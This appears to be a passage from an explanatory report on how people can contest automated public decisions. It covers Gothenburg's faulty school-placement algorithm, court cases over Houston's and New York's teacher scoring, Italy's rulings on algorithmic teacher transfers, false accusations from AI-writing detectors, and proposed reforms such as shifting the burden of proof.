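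The other figures are consistent if around 1,200 children were misplaced and the city moved about 500 of them. This is an inference, and it ignores any families who turned down a new place. Kronblad's chapter also says in one passage that "thousands" were in the wrong schools, which none of the other figures supports. An exact count may not exist, because many allocations would have been lawful, and a child could be in the right school under one and the wrong school under another.

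About 875 families appealed. The city also looked for some of the children whose parents had not. Staff checked the placements of all pupils starting year 4, the first group they dealt with, and offered new places to about 70 who were too far from home. No child had to give up a place to make room. This protected families who were happy with their school, but it also meant that a misplaced child could not get into a school that the error had filled. In July the city refused 1,600 of 2,100 requests to change school, many of them because the schools were full. (Those requests included families who wanted to move for unrelated reasons.)

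### Was the algorithm to blame?

The Gothenburg system was opaque even though it used a straight line on a map, which anyone can understand. In 2024 Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring proposed an explanation they call "multilayered blackboxing", in which the behaviour of several institutions makes a simple system impossible to examine. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms?* describes their idea of "organizational ignoring", a pattern in which public bodies keep themselves and others from seeing a fault.

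In Gothenburg, the school authority first dismissed the warnings and chose not to look closely at the results. It then failed to release the code and described the program as a support tool. The court applied a burden of proof designed for paper files, so the claimant had to prove the contents of a program that only the school authority could open. The researchers distinguish the social injustice of the misallocated school places from the legal injustice of having no way to correct them. Kronblad thinks the legal injustice matters more, because public bodies will inevitably make mistakes with new technology and courts exist to correct them.

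In the Adam Smith Institute's *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, Tim Worstall replies that the council forgot about the river and then refused to admit the mistake. He blames bureaucracy rather than algorithms, and wants more decisions left to markets, where he thinks errors get corrected.

An outside review that the school authority commissioned gives this reply some support. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), managers changed their instructions partway through, and staff had no proper system for tracking cases. Parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual administrators. The reviewers checked a sample of placements and found none that this pressure had wrongly changed.

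The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kronblad and her colleagues also blame the institutions. But the software did make matters worse. It applied one wrong rule to thousands of linked decisions on the same day, whereas staff with spreadsheets would probably have noticed the river after a few cases. It also gave managers a reason not to check, since they could see human correction as a threat to fairness. One problem with Worstall's remedy is that a private supplier can have a commercial reason for secrecy that a city doesn't have, as teachers in Houston discovered.

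The city changed its procedures, which helped later year groups. In *Skolval 2020* (2020), Göteborgs Stad promised rules that followed the school law more clearly, and in *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) it announced a six-kilometre limit for the oldest pupils from January 2021.

### Teachers against their scores

Value-added scores raise the same problem of linked results. A teacher's score compares pupils' test results with a model's predictions, which also depend on how other teachers' pupils did, so an error in one classroom's records can change scores elsewhere. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the model predicts that a class of 25 will average 70 in a test, and the class averages 66. The teacher's raw score is −4. If individual pupils typically land about 10 points above or below their predictions for reasons unrelated to teaching, chance alone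 will typically move the class average by about two points (10 ÷ √25). In a class of nine, it will typically move the average by more than three.

Houston's school district bought its scores from SAS, a software company that kept the calculations secret. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in May 2017 federal judge Stephen Smith ruled on which of their claims could go to trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

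The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. A secure teaching job counts as property. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores. The district did not check the scores itself, and an expert for the teachers testified without contradiction that nobody could verify them without SAS's equations, code and assumptions.

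The district had also told teachers that it would not correct a score after the company finished its analysis. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying for the whole analysis again and might alter everyone else's score. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If every score depends on all the others, a teacher can't confirm her own without seeing the data behind the rest, and without that data she has no basis for challenging her score, even if a court grants her a hearing.

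Smith rejected the teachers' other main claims. They had argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for job decisions, but the constitutional test for rationality is very loose and allows governments to use imprecise tools. He did not find that any particular score was wrong or that value-added models are invalid, and he did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a secret method could not be reconciled with due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

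The two sides settled that October without a trial. The district paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs and agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. The agreement did not rule out other uses of the scores, and the district could use them for dismissals again if they became verifiable. The teachers never found out whether their own scores were right.

The year before, Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, had got a single score overturned in court. The state gave her 14 out of 20 for her pupils' growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year, although her two classes had done about equally well. In both years, her pupils met the state's standards at roughly twice the statewide rate. In *Lederman v. King* (2016), the judge, Roger McDonough, found the second score arbitrary and capricious, the legal phrase for an official decision with no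 rational basis.

Lederman had better evidence than the Houston teachers because New York's method was public. Her experts could show that the model put teachers of very strong pupils at a disadvantage, since a child who already scores near the top has little room to improve. They also criticised its results for small classes and its use of a curve that put a fixed share of teachers in the lowest category however well pupils did. The state could not explain the fall in her score from 14 to 1. McDonough set her score aside but did not strike down the rating system, which the state had by then stopped using for decisions about teachers' jobs. Other teachers with equally odd scores would have had to bring their own cases, and few could rely on a spouse to represent them, as Lederman did.

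### Italy's teacher transfers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached nearly the opposite result in a case about a system much like Gothenburg's. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a program to assign tens of thousands of teachers to posts around the country. Some ended up in provinces far from home, or in types of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted.

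In April 2019 the Council of State ruled that a public authority may use an algorithm, and may have good reasons to, but that the algorithm is then part of an official decision and must meet the standards for one. People must be able to find out who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and which data it uses, and a judge must be able to review all of this. The ministry could not show how the program had produced the teachers' assignments, and the court treated this as sufficient reason to rule against it.

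In three more rulings in December 2019, the court drew on European data protection law to set out three principles: people must be able to understand the algorithm, a human must be able to check and overrule it, and it must not discriminate. The court added that a supplier's wish for confidentiality did not justify secrecy, because a company that provides a tool for official decisions has to accept the openness those decisions require.

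The Italian teachers won without having to work out what was wrong with the program, whereas Kronblad lost despite doing so correctly. In 2017, a lower court in Rome had also ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of a program used for transfers. But the first of the 2019 rulings came more than three years after the assignments, by which time many of the teachers had presumably moved house, found another post or resigned.

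### When a detector accuses a student

AI-writing detectors differ from other automated systems because their output is used as evidence in disciplinary cases. A detector scores a text based on patterns that are more typical of a language model than of a person. A teacher can compare copied text with its source, but an AI detector provides no source to compare, so an accused student is left trying to prove that she wrote the text herself.

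Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Written by AI | Written by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 882 |

Of the 98 students whose essays the detector flags, 18, or about one in five, are innocent, even though the false alarm rate is only 2%. That share depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector would flag 16 of them along with about 20 essays that students wrote themselves, and most of the accused would be innocent.

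This is a problem for the usual standard of proof in university discipline, that misconduct is more likely than not. A flag alone would meet that standard in the first example but not in the second, and a panel that relied on it in the first would punish all 18 innocent students. The panel can't tell which example matches its own case, because nobody knows how many students used AI.

Error rates differ greatly between tools. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English test by non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Newer tools can be much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested almost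 never misclassified longer passages, whether human or AI-written, while an open-source one flagged so much human writing that they judged it unsuitable for important decisions. They tested texts such as news articles, reviews and novels rather than student essays, and companies have since released newer language models. A university that wants to rely on a detector should therefore test it on its own students' work, including work by those writing in a second language.

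The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, though a dismissal does not prove that the student was innocent. Some students waited months for a decision with their results on hold, and being cleared did little for any who missed a job because of the delay. The university stopped using its detector in March 2025.

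Courts and ombudsmen have tended to look for evidence beyond a score. In early 2026, a judge in New York State overturned Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay, and told the university to clear his record. The university had relied largely on a detector. In November 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to order a high school to raise a pupil's grade. His teacher had also used detectors, but she could show that the document cited books that did not exist and that, according to its editing history, he had spent far less time on it than his classmates had needed.

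Students have had no more success using detector results as evidence in their own defence. The student ombudsman preferred the marker's account to the MBA student's detector result, and a university that benefits from that approach should hear its students' accounts on the same terms. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence than a detector's percentage score. They are still imperfect, since an honest student may have no drafts or notes because she wrote the essay in one sitting, and a nervous student may explain her own work badly.

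### Changing the rules of a challenge

Reformers propose several ways to make challenges work better. Gothenburg is a useful test for them, because the fault there is known.

| Proposal | What it would have changed in Gothenburg | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Make the authority prove that its system is lawful | The city would have had to show the court its code or lose | Somebody still has to suspect a fault and sue |
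| Let people complain as a group | Families could have pooled their placements and the cost of a lawyer | Some families had gained from the error |
| Correct everyone affected, whether or not they complained | Children whose parents never appealed would have moved too | Full schools, and less and less time before term |
| Build ways to challenge the result into the system | Parents might have caught the error before the placements became final | The authority can ignore what it hears |

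Shifting the burden of proof is the easiest of these and would probably have decided Kronblad's case. She had no way to produce the city's code, which the city could have produced in a day. Courts already do something similar when one side holds all the evidence. Kronblad cites a 2024 ruling in which Sweden's highest administrative court made a municipality account for the information behind a decision. The burden of proof also helped to decide the two American cases on IQ tests.

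A sensible compromise would require a parent to show something odd before the authority had to explain the result, such as a child who lives within sight of one school but has a place at another ten kilometres away. Otherwise, every disappointed parent could force a city to defend its software in court. This rule would do less for students accused of using AI, because a university is normally supposed to prove misconduct already. Their difficulty is that a panel may accept a detector's score as proof.

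Complaining as a group helps people gather evidence as well as share costs. They can learn almost nothing about a program from one placement, but a few hundred can be enough to work out its rule, as New York's parents showed when they pooled their lottery numbers. Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed favoured class actions on the grounds that an AI system often harms people because they belong to a group. But the members of a group need a shared interest. Houston's teachers had one, since they all stood to gain from scores they could verify. In Gothenburg, a full recalculation would have taken school places from children who were satisfied with them, and their parents might well have hired a lawyer to oppose it.

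This conflict also limits automatic correction. Raising a wrongly low grade harms other pupils little, so Ireland could correct its 2020 coding errors without waiting for appeals. School places are scarce, so someone has to decide who loses out when an error is corrected. Gothenburg chose to protect existing placements, which left most of the harm with the misplaced children. It could have added places at the fullest schools instead, but the outside reviewers warned that individual pupils might have received special treatment when some schools were expanded. Errors are easier to correct when they are found early. In May, a city can correct the program, run it again and apologise, but by October children have made friends and teachers have planned their lessons.

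Even so, automatic correction is the only one of the four proposals that reaches people who don't know anything went wrong. Appeals favour families with time, confidence and legal knowledge, so an authority that corrects only the cases it hears about adds a new inequality to the one the system caused. When an investigation finds a fault in the system, the authority should have to look for everyone the fault affected, as Gothenburg did for its year 4 pupils.

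The last proposal is meant to prevent the need for an appeal. Lyons and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Marco Almada's idea of "contestability by design". A representative group of affected people would be involved while a system is being built, and everyone would get information about the decision and a way to challenge it. Gothenburg could have sent out provisional placements with the distance it had used for each child. A parent who read that a school across the river was 1.2 kilometres away would have known what was wrong without seeing any code. Houston could have given its teachers a list of the pupils counted in each score, so that they could at least check for children they had never taught.

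Lyons and colleagues also cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that governments have used their appeals procedures to justify resisting wider reform. A well-designed complaints page could serve the same purpose. Head teachers and the people who wrote the software warned Gothenburg's school authority, but it released the placements anyway. If it had consulted parents, it could have ignored their warnings too, unless someone outside the authority had the power to stop the release.
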